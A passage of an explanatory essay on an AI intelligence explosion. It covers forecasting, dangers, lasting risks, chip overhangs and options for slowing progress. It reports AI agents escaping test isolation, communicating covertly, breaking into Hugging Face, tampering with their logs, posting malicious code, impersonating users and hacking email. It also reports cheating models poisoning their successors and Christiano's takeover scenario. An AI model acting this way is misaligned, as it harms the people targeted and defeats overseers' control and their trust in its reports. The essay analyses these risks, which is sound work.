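Some companies already publish parts of this, but they don't all cover the same parts. Regular reports would shorten the delay and make companies easier to compare. Interpreting them would still require judgement, because even METR, with eleven weeks of access, found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but still found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

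### Predicting its course

Once the phase is under way, forecasters have a big advantage over those who tried to predict it years earlier. They can measure the current pace and update their estimate of the loop's strength with each new model, and they no longer need to guess when AI will first become useful for research. Over a few months, assuming that the present pace will continue may work fairly well, since new models take time to train and deploy.

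Longer forecasts quickly diverge. Suppose the pace is 2x for the next half-year. If it stays there, the field makes two years' worth of progress in one year and four in two years. If it doubles every half-year, the totals are three and fifteen. The two forecasts are identical for six months and still fairly close after a year, but far apart after two. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but a temporary growth spurt would look much the same at first.

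Knowing how strong the loop is today doesn't fully solve this, because its strength can change. Researchers might exhaust the improvements that a given stock of chips allows, or AI might discover a much better way to learn. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next year, but it wasn't confident, and nobody knows how far software can improve after that. Forecasters may have no more evidence about when the acceleration will end than people had about when it would begin.

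Someone who forecast the pace correctly could still be wrong about which abilities arrive first. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it is superhuman in general. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, so it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to run a company or choose a good research programme.

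People's reactions make the course even harder to predict. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027, but they urge companies and governments to bring one about. If their warning persuaded enough people to slow down, the forecast could turn out wrong.

The companies themselves may find prediction harder as AI takes over more of their research. Anthropic warned in its filing that, as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" to the point where people would struggle to understand and control them. Its researchers would then have less first-hand knowledge of what was causing progress, even though they would have more data on its pace than anyone else.

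## Why would rapid acceleration be dangerous?

Advanced AI would be dangerous even if it developed slowly. People could use it to design weapons, it could put many workers out of a job, and its developers could lose control of it. A rapid acceleration would add to these dangers mainly because laws, factories and human thought couldn't keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that if everything moved ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner.

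Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of AI research, and a company or government could become too powerful for anyone else to check. Their paper attracted attention in September 2026 partly because its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. However, Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain.

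### Defences can fall behind threats

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues use this contrast to show how the same technology can help attackers more than defenders.

Suppose, as an invented example, that designing a dangerous virus takes 24 months, designing a vaccine takes 12, and making and giving the vaccine takes another 12. An attacker could release a new virus every 24 months, and each vaccination campaign would finish just as the next virus appeared. Now suppose that AI makes all design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The full response to a virus drops from 24 months to 13.2, but a new virus appears every 2.4 months, so five more are spreading before the first campaign is over. Real attackers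 would also need laboratories and materials, so they probably wouldn't gain the full factor of ten.

The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. A model that can help people design viruses might appear before its developers have reliable ways to prevent its misuse. Slower progress would give developers more time to find them, and governments more time to agree not to build some capabilities at all.

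Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, because both mostly consist of writing and checking software, but organisations still have to install the fixes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI have urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography. One discovery can make an old encryption method unsafe for everybody, but banks, hospitals and phone makers each have to replace it in their own systems.

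The best reply is that AI can also speed up defence, and that physical limits slow attackers down. AI could find software flaws before criminals do, and in some fields defenders may gain more than attackers. New technologies also need experiments, specialised materials and often official approval, so even superhuman AI might not transform the world quickly. This is reassuring about weapons that need new factories, but less so about threats that need only computers or that spread by themselves once made.

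### Important decisions in rapid succession

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would eventually speed up most of science and technology. In March 2025, they estimated that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while the amount of work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. This was because the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and better software was letting each unit of computing power do about ten times as much work as the year before. If AI ever did as much research as people and its output kept growing at that rate, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. They conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

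One thought experiment illustrates rapid acceleration by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

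People wouldn't think any faster during such a decade, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare it to the century from 1925 to 2025, with the same technological changes but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The decisions would include who may control superintelligent AI, what rights digital minds should have and who can claim resources in space. Governments usually deal with new technology by trial and error, which takes time. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a law that took two years to draft and pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress in the technology it covered. Legislators would also have to make each decision before seeing the results of the last, and some of their mistakes might be hard to reverse.

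AI advisers could help people understand their choices and negotiate agreements. But people would face some of these choices before they had an AI adviser they could trust, and politicians would still have to read, argue and vote.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that people would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, not that it would be worse overall than ordinary progress. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The decisions may therefore be more spread out than the compressed century suggests. Decisions about AI itself would probably come first, because AI research is mostly digital.

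### Losing oversight of AI research

People learn how AI systems work partly by building them. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more of the research, people will lose opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. This would be especially dangerous if a system were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.

A flaw in one AI system could pass to its successors by accident. A system that does research may choose the next model's training data, write the code that trains it and design its tests. If the system has learned to get high scores by cheating, and it designs tests that a cheating model can pass, training would reward the next model for cheating as well. A misaligned system might also pass on its flaws deliberately, for example by planting training examples that teach its successor the same goals. Chan and colleagues call this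 "poisoning" the successor's development.

Slow development doesn't prevent any of this, but it leaves more time to look for flaws. If a new model arrives every year and a thorough human inspection takes three months, inspectors can finish before the model has done much to build its successor. At ten times that pace, a new model arrives every five weeks, and two more generations will exist before the first inspection is over.

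Hinton said that people supervising AI much more intelligent than themselves would be like a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be far larger (reported in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). But unlike the child, human supervisors could have AI assistants.

Those assistants are probably the best way to deal with the speed. AI reviewers could work as quickly as AI researchers, and Claude agents have already beaten human researchers on one AI safety problem. Patel describes the hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. Christiano, whom he interviewed, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of doing this.

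People would be relying on AI to oversee AI before they knew how to make it reliable. Chan and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Safety research would also have to speed up as much as the rest of AI research. That may not happen, because AI has improved fastest at tasks where success is quick and easy to measure, and it is hard to measure whether a system will stay safe once it is more capable than its supervisors.

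### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI got around the limits the company had set. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents began communicating through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

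Kapoor and Narayanan mention other cases, in which OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Field reports Christiano's account of a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When a person got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. By late September, according to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents aren't known to have caused any harm.

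These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can cooperate, break rules and hide what they have done, even when they are only aiming for a better test score. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take power from people. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, which seems sensible here. Stronger isolation might have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been willing to attempt it.

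Faster progress would make such incidents harder to learn from. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face case in late August, the month after the attack. If progress had been ten times faster, OpenAI might have replaced the agents with much more capable ones before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Rapid progress could end that balance even between rivals who start close together. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In an invented example with two companies that far apart, the leader's pace jumps to 10x for eight months and then returns to 1x. The follower goes through the same stages four months later.

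| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Leader's advantage, in months' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | 1x | 4 |
| 2 | 10x | 1x | 22 |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 40 |
| 8 | 1x | 10x | 40 |
| 10 | 1x | 10x | 22 |
| 12 | 1x | 1x | 4 |

The follower is always four months behind on the calendar. But between the fourth and eighth months, the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress, which is more than separated the first ChatGPT from o3.

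A government with such an advantage might be able to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. Its rivals might therefore threaten or attack it before it gained that decisive lead. The prospect of an explosion could cause a conflict even if the explosion never happened.

The same advantage could help a small group seize power within a country. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, but their refusal matters less if AI can do their jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three things that would make a coup more likely: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI for a few people. In a summary of the report, Davidson and colleagues write that superhuman AI seizes power in both an AI takeover and this kind of coup, but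 in a coup it does so for a small group instead of for itself. Making AI obedient therefore wouldn't remove this danger, because the AI could be obeying the people attempting the coup.

The main reason for optimism is that capabilities spread. In the example, the leader's extra advantage disappears within four months after it slows down. But if the leader's pace is ten times as fast, the follower can be at most about 12 days behind if the gap is to stay within four months' worth of progress. Wider access also makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it gives more people the means to do harm.

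### Christiano's takeover scenario

In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned in three public lectures in Toronto of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and even an American president would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

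According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry is the automation of AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how this could lead to a takeover. The scenario starts like the Hugging Face incident, but with far more capable agents. A group of them gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and finally overthrow the US government.

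A company that foresaw this might still find it hard to stop, because someone could steal its models and carry on. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also doubts that companies and governments assess risk well enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.

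Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He called the risk over three years something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) instead describes the condition as AI companies failing to take proactive steps. The one-year figure doesn't assume full speed, so subtracting 10% from 50% doesn't give the risk for the second and third years.

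These figures are one well-informed person's judgements, not the output of a model. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. Constantin reports that his view changed partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic and because AI produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Both are evidence that AI is progressing quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether people would lose control of it.

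The estimates also depend on how likely an explosion is. Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his full-speed risk of above 10% means he expects people to lose control within the same year in at least 30% of the cases where it arrives. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion over three years can't put the chance of a takeover by this route above 20%, however dangerous they think such AI would be.

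The final step, overthrowing a government, is perhaps the most doubtful. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the recent escapes seriously but thinks it unlikely that rogue AI could seize power by military force. He would rather policymakers focus on poorly controlled military AI, which is already dangerous and would need many of the same remedies. He quotes Cotra's version of the scenario, in which governments and militaries may by then depend fully on the systems that the rogue agents control.

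A very fast acceleration would make that dependence less likely, because armed forces take years to replace their equipment. After six or twelve months, people would still command most soldiers and weapons. The agents would have to persuade, deceive or threaten those people, or find a weapon that didn't need them. Superhuman AI might manage this, but nobody has good evidence about how hard it would be.

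### The benefits of speed

A faster pace would also bring good things sooner. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring forward medical cures and new manufacturing methods by years or decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives, great material wealth and better tools for cooperation to the possible benefits. If a disease kills a million people a year, delaying a cure by five years could lead to up to five million more deaths.

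But the physical limits that slow weapons would also slow cures. AI might design a drug in a day, but doctors would still need months or years to find out whether it was safe and effective. An acceleration would probably have its first large effects in digital work, where the dangers include cyber attacks and the loss of oversight inside AI companies. Some of the dangers could therefore arrive well before most of the medical benefits.

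Many of those benefits may not need the fastest possible pace. Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and five years to test. If AI makes the design work three times as fast, the total falls from ten years to about six years and eight months. If it makes that work ten times as fast, the total falls to five and a half years, which saves only another 14 months. A very fast pace would matter much more if AI could predict a drug's effects so well that doctors could safely shorten the trials.

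## Why do some think the danger would last?

A maximum-acceleration phase might be over within a year or two, since something must eventually stop the pace from rising. The danger could outlast it for three reasons. People or AI systems might do things during the phase that nobody could later undo. Even if someone stopped the phase, the chips and knowledge behind it would still exist, so another could start. And an acceleration in software might set off further ones in chips and industry. Other writers think the danger is temporary, and that people would be much safer once it had passed.

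### Results that nobody can undo

Dictatorships usually end because the leader dies, supporters desert or rivals win. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe technologies that could remove these causes. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would need few human supporters. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose opponents before they organised, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even the leader's death might change little, because AI systems could keep carrying out the same instructions. Religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and AI might let someone copy a whole regime in the same way.

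Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Two countries might build AI systems that enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Parents might use advances in neuroscience to make their children's religious beliefs almost impossible to change.

The danger could last a very long time without being permanent. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If technology cut that chance to 0.01%, the average would be 10,000 years. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the worst version a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime makes resistance impossible. As *AI acceleration* explains, this would end humanity's potential much as extinction would.

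A temporary lead could also become permanent through resources. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build an industry in space could grow far larger than the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and is still powerful largely because of that land. They also think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the way they were first divided might never change.

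If AI systems took power for themselves, the takeover would probably be even harder to reverse, because systems able to overpower humanity could also stop it from regaining control. Humanity could also lose control without a sudden takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk, includes a scenario in which people gradually lose their influence and never recover it.

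Some chances to prevent these outcomes would disappear early. The United States and China don't know which of them will lead in superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could gain by agreeing now to share. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to agree. AI researchers could refuse to work for reckless companies, but they would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

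The argument that human values could become fixed depends on a regime's AI systems staying loyal and keeping the same goals through many generations of successors. Developers can't yet reliably give even one system the goals they intend. Until someone solves that problem, a ruler who relied on AI would risk losing power to it. This risk makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control.

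Slow progress could eventually produce the same technologies, but a rapid acceleration makes permanent results more likely because a few people might get the technologies before anyone else could respond, and because the early chances to make agreements would pass sooner. Good arrangements could also become permanent, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing them now.

### Chips and knowledge would remain

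If governments halted an acceleration, the chips would still be in data centres and researchers would still remember their methods. Anyone who had stolen a model could continue the work, which is one of Christiano's worries about a company trying to stop.

Restarting might also become easier over time. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year. If governments banned large training runs for four years but algorithms kept improving at that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train at the start would take about 1,200 at the end. Many more groups could then afford to train it, and inspectors would have a harder time finding them.

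This unused potential is called an "overhang". The argument is usually about hardware. If a pause stops companies from training better models while chips continue to improve and accumulate, progress could surge when the pause ends.

In a hypothetical example, the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year, and each fourfold increase counts as one year of progress. A three-year pause then forbids larger runs. When it ends, the supply of chips again grows fourfold a year, and within six months developers are using every chip they have.

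| Growth in chips during the pause | Largest run six months after the pause, compared with before it | Progress in those six months | Pace | Distance behind a world without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 0.5 years' worth | 1x | 3 years |
| Twofold a year | 16 times | 2 years' worth | 4x | 1.5 years |
| Fourfold a year | 128 times | 3.5 years' worth | 7x | None |

If chips double every year during the pause, progress afterwards is four times as fast as normal, but developers are still a year and a half behind where they would have been without the pause. The pause makes progress more abrupt without making any capability arrive earlier. If chips keep growing fourfold, developers catch up, and people have to adapt to three and a half years of progress in six months.

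The feedback loop could make the surge much larger. In Ord's equation for fully automated research, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to C^λ, where C is the compute available. With λ at 0.6, having 64 times as many chips makes software improve about 12 times as fast at any given level of efficiency. So an explosion that began after the number of chips had quadrupled every year for three years could be far steeper than one that began before that growth. Ord doesn't apply the equation to pauses, and the result assumes that AI could take over all the research in both cases.

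MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar reasoning to suggest that starting earlier might be safer. If researchers made more progress on algorithms now, software would have less room to improve once AI took over the research, and the loop would run short of compute sooner. The acceleration would last longer and peak lower, giving people more time to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions.

But chips might not accumulate so quickly during a pause. Companies buy them largely because better AI brings in more revenue, so a ban on better AI would probably reduce demand, although companies would still need chips to run existing models. A pause that also limited chip production would leave a much smaller overhang.

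There is little historical evidence for such surges either. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, an AI-written summary, describes an analysis that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples. This is only a weak reason for doubt, because governments have rarely halted a technology while its main input was becoming several times more plentiful each year.

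Another acceleration would therefore almost certainly remain possible after a pause, but it is much less certain that it would be faster. Even a faster acceleration might be less dangerous if people had spent the pause developing good safeguards.

### One acceleration could lead to another

A software explosion might be only the first of several, because AI could still speed up chip design and production after software improvements ran out. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each of these feedback loops could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

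| Loop | Possible increase in effective compute | Equivalent number of jumps like GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 trillion times | About 4 |
| Chip technology | A further million times | About 2 |
| Chip production | A further 100,000 times, or a billion times more than that with all the Sun's energy | 2 to 5 |

These are rough guesses about limits that nobody has come close to. They also assume that a thousandfold increase in effective compute will keep producing the same gain in ability. But they suggest that hardware could still bring very large gains after software stops improving.

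Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and 90% for all three loops together. If the three loops together would accelerate progress whenever software alone would, there is about a 40% chance that software fails to accelerate progress by itself but that progress accelerates later, once AI can also design and make chips. A stall in the software loop would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed. None of these figures include the effect of human obstacles.

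MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" beyond AI itself once robots can build factories, power plants and more robots with little human labour. Judging by current manufacturing rates, output could double every few years or even months. People use energy equivalent to only about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would allow a hundredfold increase in energy use. If output doubled every year, industry would take almost seven years to use that much energy. A much larger industry could also build much larger nuclear arsenals.

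Later accelerations would probably give more warning, because chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. Different countries might also lead them. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely concentrate power in the United States, among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An acceleration that included chip design would involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and one with factories as well might favour China and the Gulf states.

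This could weaken the argument that the first phase would settle who holds power. A company that led in software might still depend on foreign factories, which would let other countries bargain with it. But if it used its early lead to gain control of the factories, each later acceleration would strengthen its position.

An entirely new kind of AI could also restart the process. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen, for instance, if a narrow system found a much better way to learn. It could happen long after an earlier acceleration had ended, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is.

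### Risks of a transition and risks of a state

Whether the danger lasts depends on what kind of risk it is. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished between state risks and transition risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth in the next thousand years than in the next ten. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and it ends when the change is complete. Creating the first superintelligence might be a transition risk, whereas living for centuries in a world where anyone could design a deadly virus would be a state risk.

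The table compares the chance of catastrophe in three invented cases.

| Time from now | 0.2% risk every year | One transition with a 20% risk, then no risk | One transition with a 20% risk, then 0.02% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 years | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 20% | 34% |
| 10,000 years | Almost 100% | 20% | 89% |

The transition looks much worse for the first century, but after about 112 years the constant yearly risk adds up to more. If the transition removed all later danger, even a 20% risk could be worth taking for long-term survival. The last column shows that, over very long periods, cutting the yearly risk to a tenth only delays catastrophe unless the risk keeps falling.

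Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to people who are already alive. He compares them to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying of the disease. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence were developed, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

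The 97% limit depends heavily on medicine defeating ageing. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, and it doesn't count future generations. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

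Bostrom does consider delay in the rest of the paper, where he describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of the transition. In that model, waiting makes sense as long as each year raises the chance of a successful transition by a larger percentage than the yearly background risk. Suppose another year of safety research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.2% yearly risk to humanity, people should wait. But a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so someone who cared only about living people's lifespans would launch. Much of the disagreement about whether to hurry is therefore about whose survival matters, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

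### Would the danger fall afterwards?

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation is powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control its technology. Ord takes a similar view in his book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. He hopes humanity will grow wiser and become much safer.

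If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after the first two centuries, the chance would be about 69%.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is very high, and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, must assume the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. An action that cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add only a tenth of a century, because the risk in every later century would still be 20%. If the risk instead stayed at 20% for two centuries and then fell to 0.1% per century, the same action would add 16 centuries. If the risk took fifty centuries to fall, the action would again add only about a tenth of a century.

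He illustrates this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, that person should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have. So if the danger from AI is lasting, preventing a catastrophe this century would matter less for the distant future, though just as much to the people alive now.

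Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end soon. He thinks the argument that growing wisdom will end it lacks detail. Greater international unity, for example, would encourage countries to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would increase the number of people either country considers less than sevenfold. He thinks this increase is too small to explain how far the danger would have to fall.

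Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 a century. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine able to control Earth would probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but building them would take far too long to end the danger soon.

He sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself could end the danger. He mentions the suggestion that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk, but says the question is too large for his paper. A sufficiently capable AI might detect new viruses early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Such an AI would be a much stronger reason to expect safety than a gradual growth in wisdom.

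But an authority able to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to prevent any rebellion. If it served a small group or had the wrong goals, it would replace a temporary danger with a permanent one. So a low chance of extinction after the phase wouldn't by itself mean that the danger had passed.

### Can faster progress reduce the total risk?

If people are living through a dangerous period, it might be safer to get through it quickly. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an AI investment firm, make this argument mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They first suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If the risk eventually falls towards zero, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. If it never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make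 it more likely.

In their model, the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks. In one example, the chance of survival is 65% and the yearly risk is 0.1%, growing by 2% a year. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes that decade's risk, about 0.011, from X and raises the chance of survival to 65.7%. This small gain comes even though the leap makes the world more dangerous at first. Stopping progress would leave the yearly risk at 0.1% forever, which would eventually make catastrophe certain.

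The result holds only if safeguards speed up as much as everything else. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, good safeguards arrive in year 20, and the risk is 1% a year in between. The total risk is then 9.6%. If everything happens twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts five years and the total falls to 4.9%. If only the dangerous technology comes sooner, in year 5, the period lasts 15 years and the total rises to 14%.

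Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limitation and give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. An intelligence explosion would probably be unbalanced in this way, because it would speed up software much more than laws, factories or international agreements. Their basic argument therefore gives little support to a rapid acceleration in AI, even if it is right about economic growth in general.

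They also explain why the danger might fall as people get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to a richer society, and survival matters more because its future is better, so it should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after a similar one proposed for pollution.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the cause of risk, when the greatest dangers come from technology itself. In the 2024 model, more advanced technology raises the risk directly, which addresses this objection. Thorstad also objected that countries spend too little on global safety because each would rather leave the cost to others. This objection still applies, because the model assumes that a single planner chooses the best policy. *The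 Economics of p(doom)* likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that richer societies tend to be more cautious, but they point out that this helps only if the wealth from AI arrives before the catastrophic risks do. If the first large effects of an acceleration are in software and cyber attacks, the risks may well come first.

The calculation changes again if each new technology brings a transition risk. Suppose a series of dangerous experiments takes 20 years, with a 1% risk each year and a total risk of 18%. If the experiments are done twice as fast, they take ten years. The total risk then falls to 10% if the yearly risk stays at 1%, remains about 18% if the yearly risk doubles, and rises to 26% if it triples. Doubling the speed therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles.

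Trammell and Aschenbrenner model yearly risk as proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta). If safety measures stay the same, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. A good policy response can raise this threshold to 1 + β/(γ−1), where β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces risk and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This β is unrelated to the one in the equation for AI research.

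If β, γ and ζ are all 2, doubling the speed for a short stretch would double the risk of that stretch if there were no response, but would lower it by about a fifth with the best response. This works better when one safety measure covers many experiments at once, as when officials test wastewater for new diseases, than when every experiment needs its own protection. A reliable way to make any AI system safe would be the first kind of measure, and inspecting each new model would be the second.

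In a newer paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster makes the transition more dangerous, so the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible.

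AI research may already be like this at moderate speeds, and it almost certainly would be during an explosion, when new models would arrive faster than people could inspect them. Faster AI inspectors could raise the safe speed, but only if people had good reason to trust them.

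## Could it be slowed, steered or stopped?

People could probably slow an acceleration in AI research, because it depends on a few companies, the chips they use and the people who decide what those chips run. Two of the companies have already held back briefly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. It is much less clear whether anyone could slow the whole field, or do so once progress had become very fast.

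Chan and colleagues set out most of the options open to governments, and people inside the AI companies have proposed others.

| Means of control | What it would act on | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | How capable models may become, or how quickly they may improve | Every leading company, or a regulator with power over them |
| Waiting period | When a company may start using a new model for AI research | Every leading company, or a regulator |
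| Conditions for continuing | Whether automated research may go on without better safeguards | A regulator, or each company's leaders |
| Evaluators inside companies | What outsiders know about research and unreleased models | The company, unless the law requires it |
| Oversight of data centres | The chips that run AI researchers and their experiments | Data-centre operators and their governments |
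| Halt to algorithmic research | The search for better training methods | Every company near the frontier |
| International agreement | Any of these, in several countries | At least the United States and China |

### Speed limits and ceilings

A limit on capability could restrict either how fast models improve or how capable they become, and the choice affects who benefits. Suppose one company's best model scores 170 on a capability index and a rival's scores 160. If each company may add up to 15 points a year, the leader can stay ten points ahead. If neither may go above 175, the leader has to stop after gaining five points, and the rival can catch up.

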